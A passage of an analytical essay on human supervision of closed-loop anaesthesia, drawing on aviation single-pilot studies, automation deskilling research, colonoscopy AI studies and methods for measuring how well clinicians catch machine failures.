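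EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of flying with only one pilot at the controls. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that safety equivalent to that of a two-pilot cockpit "can currently not be demonstrated". Cameras and eye trackers can't yet detect a pilot's incapacitation as reliably as a colleague can. In an older simulation, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A resting pilot also can't take over at full capacity straight away, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

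The lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report the experiments on normal flight and system failures. Designers of human supervision also easily forget that a pilot who has to stay strapped in for two and a half hours can't go to the toilet.

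The direct evidence on sleep and fatigue is thin. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, wanted ten crews but recruited only five. For three crews, news of an airport closure interrupted the single-pilot period after 67 minutes, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews finished the period and faced the same problems afterwards. The researchers found no difference in how fast the crews dealt with the fire. But one of the three pilots who woke early didn't feel fit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs.

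With so few crews, the similar times don't show that waking to an emergency is safe. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue, but the pilots had arrived at the simulator at three in the morning, so the early start may explain much of it.

Pilots' unions welcomed the conclusions. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation should support two pilots and can't make up for a missing one. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that European pilots saw the study as validating their concerns. The study's findings on cross-checking and incapacitation don't depend on the unions' interest in protecting jobs, which anaesthetists' societies share.

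On present evidence, EASA is right to wait. Two-pilot flying is already very safe, and the people who want to change it should have to show that the alternative is as safe. The manufacturers can fairly reply that failing to demonstrate equivalent safety doesn't prove danger, and that the researchers couldn't evaluate the new cockpit systems properly, though this was because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details.

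Before the study came out, EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA now says that it can't show equivalent safety with current cockpits and that more research must come first. Its rulemaking will focus on "smart cockpit" technology, including monitoring of pilots' alertness, and airlines will have to prove its benefit with two pilots on board. EASA hasn't abandoned reduced-crew operations, but it wants experience with this technology before anyone removes the second pilot.

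Another risk is that the conditions attached to a reduced crew can lapse once the crew has shrunk. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that on 28 September the US regulator, the FAA, said it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain small jets designed for two, and would rescind the existing ones by separate action. The FAA found poor records and improper checks, and 13 of 14 holders of one kind of exemption had failed to answer its requests or meet its conditions. The jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citation jets flown by one pilot, but this doesn't measure the effect of a second pilot because it doesn't compare one pilot with two.

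Hospitals can't apply EASA's answer directly, because many patients already have only one anaesthetist from start to finish. In aviation terms, anaesthesia has long been a single-pilot operation, including take-off and landing. EASA asked whether one pilot with new technology could match two, whereas a hospital would need to ask whether one anaesthetist with a closed loop is at least as safe as one without it. Having one anaesthetist watch several patients under automated anaesthesia would be a larger change, and the hospital would need to show how each patient would get help if two deteriorated at once.

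### What an operating theatre can borrow

The evidence is best for checklists in emergencies. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding and cardiac arrest. Teams missed 6% of essential steps with a checklist and 23% when working from memory. The study didn't include a failed closed loop, but a takeover also involves several steps that people can forget under pressure. A department could write a one-page checklist for leaving automatic mode and keep it on the pump stand.

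Routine checklists have a more mixed record. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate in eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. In 101 Ontario hospitals, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a fall only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Both studies compared results before and after the change, so neither isolates the effect of the checklist. Perhaps staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. A pre-use check of a closed-loop system could also become box-ticking unless a second person has to respond, for example by reading a syringe label back.

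Airline-style team training teaches junior staff to speak up and senior staff to listen. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at 74 American veterans' hospitals with the training, compared with 7% at 34 that hadn't yet received it. The hospitals weren't assigned at random and the programme also included briefings and checklists, so it's hard to say how much the training itself contributed.

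Airlines also restrict conversation through the "sterile cockpit" rule, which in the United States bans non-essential activity during taxiing, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. Michael Broom and colleagues (2011) observed 30 anaesthetics and heard unrelated conversation during 28 of the 30 awakenings, which were also noisier than the inductions. A similar rule for induction and awakening would be easy and inexpensive to adopt. Less noise would make alarms easier to hear, but there is little evidence that quiet alone reduces harm to patients. The rule also would not cover sudden bleeding in the middle of an operation, so the anaesthetist needs the authority to call for quiet at any time.

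Callouts would also be easy to try. The anaesthetist could announce each change of mode, a propofol target that has risen by half, and the last minutes before incision. The assistant would know to ask if an expected callout didn't come. This would give the assistant a small, specific monitoring task without treating them as a second anaesthetist. No trial seems to have tested callouts with a closed loop, and pilots' 25% miss rate suggests they would be unreliable as the only safeguard.

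Hospitals would probably gain most in the long run from recording the data automatically. Many airlines review data from ordinary flights as well as accidents, looking for events such as an approach that was too fast. A hospital could search its records of BIS, pump rates, alarms and mode changes for cases in which the propofol rate doubled and nobody touched the controls for five minutes. Anaesthetists will accept this more readily if the department puts learning ahead of discipline when it uses the records, as airlines usually try to do.

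## Keeping manual skill when the machine does the routine work

The best-known account of how automation affects an operator's skill comes from industry. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who monitor automated plants and take control when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's argument has five steps.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
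2. The operator therefore takes over when something unusual has happened, which needs more skill than an ordinary day.
3. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a beginner.
4. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
5. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills on the manual one, but their successors will not have done so.

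Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

The first two steps clearly hold for anaesthesia. AsisTIVA leaves the anaesthetist to manage the airway, bleeding and faults. The third depends on how many cases a hospital automates. Tokushima's whole department automates only about 14 cases a month, so its anaesthetists are more likely to be out of practice at using the machine than at dosing by hand. Even if automation became routine, anaesthetists would still have to dose manually for the patients PMDA excludes, who are pregnant women, heart surgery patients and the sickest patients. But large hospitals often give those patients to specialists, so an anaesthetist who spends the year on healthier patients might hardly ever choose a propofol dose.

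People who lack practice misjudge the size and timing of adjustments. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. The same mistake is easy to make with propofol because it acts after a delay. Suppose BIS is 60 and an anaesthetist raises the infusion rate, sees no change after a minute and raises it again. Both increases then take effect, BIS falls to 30, and the anaesthetist cuts the rate too far. A more serious problem arises if BIS doesn't respond during a takeover, because someone who no longer trusts their own dosing can't easily tell whether the dose was too small or the drug is leaking out of the line.

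Bainbridge distinguishes losing manual skill from losing track of the current situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An anaesthetist who has half-watched a case for two hours lacks that feel for the patient. Practice on other patients can't supply it, because it comes only from following the case.

### What an anaesthetist could lose

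Hand skills are the least at risk. In automated cases, the anaesthetist still places cannulas and breathing tubes and ventilates patients with a mask. The only hand skill that automation replaces is operating the pumps. People can relearn this quickly, but they should not have to search for the controls during a takeover.

Dosing judgement is more at risk of fading. It includes knowing roughly what dose a frail 80-year-old needs, giving more remifentanil before the surgeon cuts, and waiting long enough to see the effect of a change. The software does most of this in automatic mode, so the anaesthetist can go months without making these decisions.

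Trainees who learn mainly in automatic mode may never acquire that judgement, whereas an experienced anaesthetist who has grown rusty can probably regain it with some practice. This is Bainbridge's fifth step, and a department could miss it for years because its senior staff could still rescue a case.

### What happened to pilots' skills

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two said they sometimes also switched off the flight director, which calculates what the pilot should do with the controls.

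Their hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, and on 5 of 48 when flying from the basic instruments alone. That difference could be due to chance. Pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while following the flight director by hand and 2 of 32 without it. A department that lets staff give some drugs automatically and others by hand should also train them to do so.

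Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. None of them practised doing so. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they should have abandoned the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum, and only one finished without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the old radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten the procedure, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that this mental picture is something "you have to build", rely on and update.

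The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings that would normally alert the crew. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, only 11 of 16 visibly checked it against another, and 12 followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in regular training did no better, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

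These results suggest that dosing judgement will fade sooner than the ability to pass a breathing tube. Casner and colleagues also cite an experiment from 1971 in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up, while their memory for procedures and their mental calculations got significantly worse. The newer study is weaker evidence of decline because it tested each pilot only once, with no earlier score to show how much of the trouble was new.

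Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner's group suspect that pilots keep their skills partly by following what the automation does. If so, anaesthetists could help maintain theirs by predicting the software's next dose, which has no downside for anyone. But a correlation among 16 pilots can't establish that paying attention preserves skill, because people who navigate well may find it easier to stay interested.

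### What happened to doctors' skills

The trials of AsisTIVA give no direct evidence on deskilling, because they measured how well the machine controlled the anaesthetic, not how well the anaesthetists dosed by hand after months of using it. There is little evidence on doctors from other sources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured deskilling in clinicians.

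*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After its introduction, the software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

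Doctors working without the software found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest falls also came at the centres with the highest starting rates, and chance alone tends to produce that pattern when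 an unusually good spell ends.

Another result makes the patients a more likely explanation. With the software running, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had it. If the software helps at all, the rate should have gone up. The doctors may have searched less carefully even with the software on, but it's simpler to suppose that there was less to find. The Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters from other doctors, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

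Later studies haven't reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. It counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
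|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of skill that wears off within a few weeks could show up in Poland and not in Norway. The Polish arrangement is closer to anaesthesia, because an anaesthetist has to take over in the middle of a year of automatic cases, with no time to get back into practice.

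A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues also compared aided and unaided examinations over the same period. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies in three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that in unaided examinations, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. Doctors may have improved for other reasons during those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies show that deskilling is possible but not that it is usual.

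Evidence from colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to closed-loop anaesthesia. The colonoscopist still steers the instrument and looks at every stretch of bowel while a program points things out. In automatic mode the anaesthetist doesn't make the dosing decisions, so there is more practice to lose.

The evidence on trainees is more encouraging than Bainbridge would have predicted. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no worse after the software was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned with such software later did better colonoscopies, though it studied only six people. Software that draws a box around a polyp probably teaches beginners what polyps look like, but anaesthesia trainees learn very little from a propofol rate that changes automatically unless they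 have to guess the new rate first.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. In one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual. Anaesthetists may also choose to work manually if their department lets them. But the pilots' answers suggest that a department shouldn't rely on voluntary practice, since the pilots who did it mostly left the flight director on.

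Planned manual cases give anaesthetists regular practice. Suppose an anaesthetist does 400 suitable cases a year, or about 33 a month, and the department runs one in ten manually. The anaesthetist then gets 40 practice cases a year, about three a month, and at two and a half hours each they provide 100 hours of choosing doses. The department should schedule these cases, because picking one in ten at random would leave an anaesthetist with none in about 3% of months (0.9³³).

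A fixed proportion works badly for people who do fewer cases, as the table shows.

| Suitable cases a year | Practice cases at one in ten | Share needed for two a month |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 6% |
| 150 | 15 | 16% |
| 60 | 6 | 40% |

The part-time anaesthetist in the bottom row would go two months between practice cases, so a minimum number of manual cases per month is a better rule than a percentage.

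No trial has tested how many manual cases a year are enough. Forty, or about three a month, is far more practice than the pilots had at navigating without their computer, and is probably enough to keep an experienced anaesthetist competent at routine dosing. It is less likely to prepare anyone for a takeover. In a planned manual case the anaesthetist chooses every dose from the start and has learned the patient's response by the first incision, whereas a takeover begins mid-case with a misleading number on the screen. Some of the 40 cases should therefore begin in automatic mode and switch to manual at a quiet moment in the second hour.

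A few practice cases should also use plain rates in millilitres per hour, because an anaesthetist used to choosing a target concentration may have to set them if the software crashes. If the screen still shows the dose the software would have chosen, someone should cover it so that the anaesthetist can't copy it. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director's cues by hand does enough to keep pilots' skills sharp.

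Real faults are too rare to keep an anaesthetist in practice. If a clinician has to take over from the machine once in 1,000 cases, an anaesthetist with 360 automatic cases a year will do so about once every three years. Simulators can fill that gap. Two half-day sessions a year for 20 anaesthetists take 20 working days in total, plus the trainers' time and room hire. Much of the teaching can be done with simpler tools. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator was good enough for learning an industrial plant's basic behaviour, and a laptop running a standard propofol model would let people practise allowing for the delay between dose and effect. The full simulator is for rehearsing the whole takeover with a team under time pressure.

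Skills learned in one good session may last quite a while. Sylvain Boet and colleagues (2011) taught anaesthetists an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the front of the neck, and the anaesthetists still had the skill a year after a single simulator session. However, working out why BIS is rising has no fixed sequence of steps like that procedure. Trainers should change the fault each time and introduce some faults without warning, so that staff learn how to look for a cause instead of memorising three causes.

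For trainees, the obvious safeguard is to require competence in manual mode before they may use automatic mode. PMDA's approval condition already requires knowledge and experience, but it doesn't set a number of manual cases. In research on hand skills, Christoph Konrad and colleagues (1998) found that beginners needed an average of 57 attempts to reach a 90% success rate at passing a breathing tube. There is no comparable figure for dosing propofol. A department could instead set a performance standard, such as keeping BIS between 35 and 55 for 85% of the time over 20 consecutive cases. The experienced anaesthetists in the Japanese trial kept it in that range for 90% of the time. The drawback is that trainees start using automatic mode later, and somebody senior has to supervise the manual cases.

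Periodic testing could use the same measure, and van de Sande and colleagues similarly want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. But individual scores are unreliable when they come from few cases. If an anaesthetist's time in range varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and they do 40 manual cases a year, a change of less than about 7 points from one year to the next could be chance. With six cases a year, a change of up to about 17 points could be. A poor score is too unreliable to justify stopping anyone from working, but it should lead to a simulator session or a few manual cases with a colleague.

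### Should a patient have a manual case for the sake of practice?

A patient chosen for a practice case gets slightly less steady control so that other patients will be safer. The sacrifice looks small at present, because manual dosing is ordinary care almost everywhere and nobody has shown that patients end up healthier with closed loops, even though these hold BIS nearer its target. Similarly, the Polish researchers said they allowed unaided colonoscopies because aided and unaided procedures were both part of routine practice.

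A rough calculation shows when manual practice does more good than harm. Suppose the anaesthetist with 40 manual and 360 automatic cases a year uses a machine that fails dangerously once in 1,000 cases, and practice raises the chance of a safe rescue from 70% to 90%. Practice then spares an average of 0.072 patients a year from serious harm (360 × 0.001 × 0.2), or about one patient for every 550 manual cases. It is worthwhile if each manual case adds less than a 1 in 550 risk of equally serious harm.

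It almost certainly adds less than that. NAP5, a 2014 audit in the UK and Ireland, found about one report of accidental awareness for every 19,000 general anaesthetics, so even a machine that eliminated it would not change the answer. If the machine failed only once in 10,000 cases, the threshold would drop to about 1 in 5,500, and the answer would be less clear. A more reliable machine gives staff less experience of faults, as Bainbridge warned, but it also weakens the case for practising on patients. The 20-point improvement is also a guess. If simulator sessions could achieve most of it, the department should use those first, because they put no patients at risk.

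Every patient benefits from having an anaesthetist who can dose by hand, so it is fair to give every suitable patient the same chance of being a practice case. It would be wrong to pick the people least likely to ask questions. The department can leave out patients for whom steady control matters most, such as those who are frail or have had accidental awareness before. The anaesthetist should be free to stop the exercise if the case becomes difficult.

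Hospitals should tell patients beforehand that either a person or a machine may adjust their drugs, and respect a clear preference where they can. If later trials show that automatic control prevents deaths or lasting confusion, this general notice won't be enough. An anaesthetist who ran a case manually would then be withholding a better treatment, and would need to ask that patient's permission.

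## Judging whether the supervision works

A hospital that relies on a clinician to catch a machine's failures should know how often the clinician succeeds, but nobody knows this for automated anaesthesia. The rescue rates of 70% and 90% in the calculations on manual practice were guesses, and several recent critics of medical AI would expect such guesses to be too high.

### The case against the watching clinician

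In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a commentary in JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that health care relies too heavily on human vigilance to make AI safe. They want designers to find ways to make that vigilance more effective.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's answer may lead to a needless biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to justify the decision and may be liable if the tool was right. Oversight of this kind assumes that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably spot errors in complex software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this assumption is fragile and shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

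In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, similarly says a growing body of research shows that doctors are poorly prepared to supervise medical AI. They lack the time to double-check, many have never learned how these systems go wrong, and they tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Often no suitable doctor is available. If a tool does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check it, Price told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool". The same problem limits AsisTIVA as an answer to Japan's shortage of anaesthetists.

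The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) sets out Price's remedies. For now, hospitals should give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles that don't set them up for failure. In the longer run, developers should test AI with minimal supervision, and experts should audit random samples of its work.

Supervision could make results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI. The equivalent in anaesthesia would be a clinician who keeps overriding a closed-loop system that controls BIS better than they do. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, also thinks the clinician could become the weak link as machines improve, but says relying on human oversight is still justified because current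 AI systems are fragile.

Nearly all of this concerns clinicians who review an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. The complaint about time hardly applies to an anaesthetist who has three hours and one patient. The complaint about knowledge is also weaker, since the anaesthetist knows the drugs and can learn the rules of a controller with fixed equations. But the complaint about attention is stronger, because an anaesthetist may never see a closed loop fail, whereas a radiologist whose software makes a mistake every day soon learns how it tends to go wrong.

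### What else the anaesthetist is doing there

Anaesthetists can reply that watching the machine is a small part of their job. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, list the parts of an anaesthetic for which a supervising anaesthesiologist (the American term for a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia) should be present. They include induction, turning the patient face down, and removing the breathing tube. The list also covers prolonged low oxygen, a fast heart rate and extreme blood pressure. (Placing a line in an artery is there because of billing rules.)

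In a year of records from a Philadelphia hospital, these physiological problems accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes. Planned tasks took up the rest, and AsisTIVA would take over hardly any of them. Treating the patient can also reveal a fault in the machine. For example, an anaesthetist who checks the arm because the pulse has risen may find propofol leaking under the skin.

Rescuing patients from bleeding or airway trouble is a good reason to keep an anaesthetist in the room, but it doesn't show that the anaesthetist makes the machine safe. Suppose that in 10,000 automated cases the anaesthetist rescues 50 such patients and the machine fails dangerously five times. An anaesthetist who missed all five failures would still have saved 50 people, but the hospital would be wrong to count that anaesthetist as protection against software failures.

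### Measuring the safeguard

A department needs to know what share of failures its clinicians catch in time, how long they take to notice, and how often they step in unnecessarily. Real failures are too rare to measure most of this, so the department has to use simulated ones.

If a machine fails dangerously in 1 of 2,000 cases, a clinician who catches 90% of those failures will miss one in 1 of 20,000 cases, and a clinician who catches 50% will miss one in 1 of 4,000.

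Suppose a department runs 20 drills and its staff catch the fault in 18 of them, or 90%. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, staff would still catch 18 or more faults in about one of every 40 sets of 20 drills. The table shows how slowly this range narrows as the number of drills increases.

| Faults caught in drills | True catch rate (95% interval) | Cases with an uncaught failure |
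|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 160,000 |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 60,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 41,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 32,000 |

A department of twenty anaesthetists who each do two simulator sessions a year gets 40 drills a year, so it would need five years to reach the 200 drills in the bottom row. Hospitals that use the same system should pool their results.

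People in a simulator expect trouble, so trainers should vary the emergency. The patient might bleed in one session, the ventilator might fail in another, and the closed loop might drift without an alarm in a third, after an hour of routine work. This takes longer, but a drill in which the fault appears after five minutes is weak evidence of how well a clinician watches in the third hour of a real case.

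Airport security software tests screeners at work by inserting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screeners spot them. Nobody should corrupt a real patient's readings for a test, but a hospital could show a harmless marker on a second copy of the trend screen and time how long the anaesthetist takes to acknowledge it. This would test whether the anaesthetist is looking, though not whether they would understand a fault.

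The average time staff take to notice a fault can be misleading. Suppose a clinician has to notice a failed propofol line within 150 seconds to fix it in time. Staff in one department notice at 90 seconds in all 20 drills. In another, they notice at 20 seconds in 16 drills and at five minutes in the other four. The second department has the better average (76 seconds), but its staff noticed too late in one drill out of five. Departments should therefore report the share of drills in which staff noticed before the deadline, counting from the moment the fault began.

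Unneeded interventions matter because a clinician could catch every failure by switching to manual dosing whenever a reading fluctuated. If clinicians took over needlessly in 5% of 2,000 cases, there would be 100 unneeded takeovers, against an average of 0.9 that rescue a patient. The unneeded takeovers would cancel the benefit only if about one in 110 did as much harm as an uncaught failure. Manual dosing is ordinary care, so the real risk is probably much lower, and departments shouldn't discourage clinicians from taking over on a reasonable suspicion.

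Fault-free drills show whether a clinician has good judgement or just a low threshold for taking over. On d′, the measure of sensitivity used in vigilance research, a clinician who catches 90% of faults and takes over in 5% of fault-free drills scores 2.93. One who catches 95% but takes over in 40% of fault-free drills scores only 1.90, and probably needs help telling real faults from noise.

### Why a low number of takeovers proves little

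Most departments will have a count of takeovers long before they have any drill results. A low count doesn't establish that the machine is safe or that nobody is paying attention. The table illustrates this for a department with one necessary takeover in 2,000 cases.

| Dangerous failures | Share caught | Necessary takeovers | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
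| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

These are averages, and all three departments would report the same number. To tell them apart, somebody has to look for the failures that clinicians missed. These can easily go unrecorded, since a patient who had far too much propofol for 40 minutes may simply wake slowly. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, says that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that people don't always report even an obvious injury to the US regulator. A JAMA Summit report calls for health systems to track AI with tools like those used to monitor drugs after approval, according to Stanford Medicine (2025).

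If hospitals record pump and monitor data automatically, they can estimate how many dangerous failures clinicians missed, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose several hospitals pool 24,000 automated cases, in which clinicians reported six dangerous failures. Reviewers then search the recordings without seeing the clinicians' reports or the mode changes. They find eight failures, including four of the six that clinicians reported. Clinicians therefore caught half of the failures the reviewers found, which suggests that they caught half of all failures. The estimated total is 12 (6 × 8 / 4), including two that neither group found.

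The method assumes that the reviewers are no more likely to find a failure the clinicians caught than one the clinicians missed. In practice, both groups find the obvious failures, so the true catch rate is probably below half. Four out of eight is also compatible with any true rate from 16% to 84%. At their present pace, the three Japanese hospitals would need decades to collect 24,000 cases, so drills are the only way to get an answer soon.

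### Better self-checks, attention monitors and remote help

If people are unreliable watchers, a machine could do some of the watching. AsisTIVA's software could, for example, sound an alarm when BIS and the estimated propofol concentration rise together, or when a dose leaves the range expected for the patient. The interview study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* supports this approach. Its participants worried about AI that would need constant human attention, and preferred AI that runs background checks on both people and machines.

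Suppose self-checking catches 80% of failures and the clinician catches half. If their misses are independent, 10% of failures escape both (0.2 × 0.5), so the rate of uncaught failures is 1 in 20,000, the same as for a clinician working alone who catches 90%. If the clinician catches only failures that the software also catches, the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Engineers can run a self-check on thousands of recorded and artificial faults overnight, so they can measure its catch rate far more precisely than a person's. That makes it the best of these options to try first. But the software relies on what its sensors measure, so it can't detect a wet drape. It can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and every new check adds false alarms.

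A camera or brainwave sensor could instead monitor the clinician. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that systems already exist to detect and respond to drowsiness in drivers, but that air traffic control has hardly any. According to the paper, detecting a lapse is the easier part. The system must also respond usefully, for example by alerting a supervisor or starting a handover, without disrupting the work.

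Lapses are also hard to detect when they are uncommon. Suppose an anaesthetist is inattentive for 5% of a three-hour case, or 9 minutes out of 180. A monitor that judges each minute correctly 90% of the time would give about eight correct alerts and 17 false ones, or one alert every seven minutes. That would be intolerable if each alert summoned a supervisor. It might be acceptable if each alert only reminded the anaesthetist to look at the cannula and the doses, which they should be doing every few minutes anyway. A simple timer could also give 25 reminders, but only one or two would coincide with a lapse. No study seems to have tested either the monitor or the timer in automated anaesthesia. Many anaesthetists would also reasonably want to know who would see the monitor's records.

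Remote support adds a second clinician who watches from elsewhere and telephones when something looks wrong. In the TECTONICS trial in St Louis, Christopher King and colleagues (2024) assigned more than 70,000 operations to ordinary care or to extra support from a control room. They found no clear effect on deaths, confusion, kidney injury or breathing failure after surgery. All the patients already had anaesthesia staff in the room, so there may have been little left for the remote clinicians to catch. A remote clinician might do more in a closed-loop case, where staff in a busy room can easily miss a slow change in dose that is clear on a trend graph. But a remote clinician can't put back a breathing tube, so remote support can't replace the person at the bedside.

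### One clinician for several patients

Shared supervision, in which one clinician oversees several automated patients at once, is the option that would save the most staff. Its basic problem is that two patients may need help together. Suppose each patient needs the clinician's attention for one-sixth of the time, or half an hour in a three-hour case, and that these periods are independent. With four patients, the chance that no more than one needs attention at a given moment is

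(5/6)⁴ + 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³ = 0.868

so two or more need it together about 13% of the time.

| Patients per clinician | Time when two or more need attention | Minutes in a three-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 5 |
| 3 | 7% | 13 |
| 4 | 13% | 24 |

Clinicians can reduce the problem by covering for each other. If two clinicians each look after their own four patients, at least one of them has too many calls about 25% of the time. If they share all eight, they have too many calls only when three or more patients need attention at once, about 13% of the time.

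Assuming that critical moments in different rooms are independent underestimates how often they coincide, because hospitals start many operations at the same hour. Epstein and Dexter used data from 24 operating rooms and found that one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms would have been too few to cover all the critical moments on 35% of days. The worst shortages were mostly before eight in the morning. Earlier simulations based on French hospitals also predicted that the risk would peak at the start of the day, and that adding an anaesthesiologist with no assigned room would greatly reduce it.

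A shortage in such a model doesn't always mean that a patient is in danger. Abouleish and Stead replied to Epstein and Dexter that a team may delay a case until an anaesthesiologist is free. That is possible when the patient is waiting for induction, but a haemorrhage needs immediate treatment.

The largest study of outcomes is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), which analysed 578,815 major operations at 23 American hospitals. It matched patients by health, operation and hospital, then counted deaths and serious complications within 30 days.

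| Overlapping operations per anaesthesiologist | Deaths or major complications |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

If the staffing caused the difference, spreading anaesthesiologists across more rooms harmed one extra patient for every 145 operations in the busiest group, compared with the group covering up to two rooms. Something else may have caused it, because hospitals may spread their anaesthesiologists most thinly on days that are bad for other reasons, and matching can't account for causes that nobody recorded. Still, harm rose with each step up in the number of rooms covered, which is a reason not to assume that four rooms are as safe as two.

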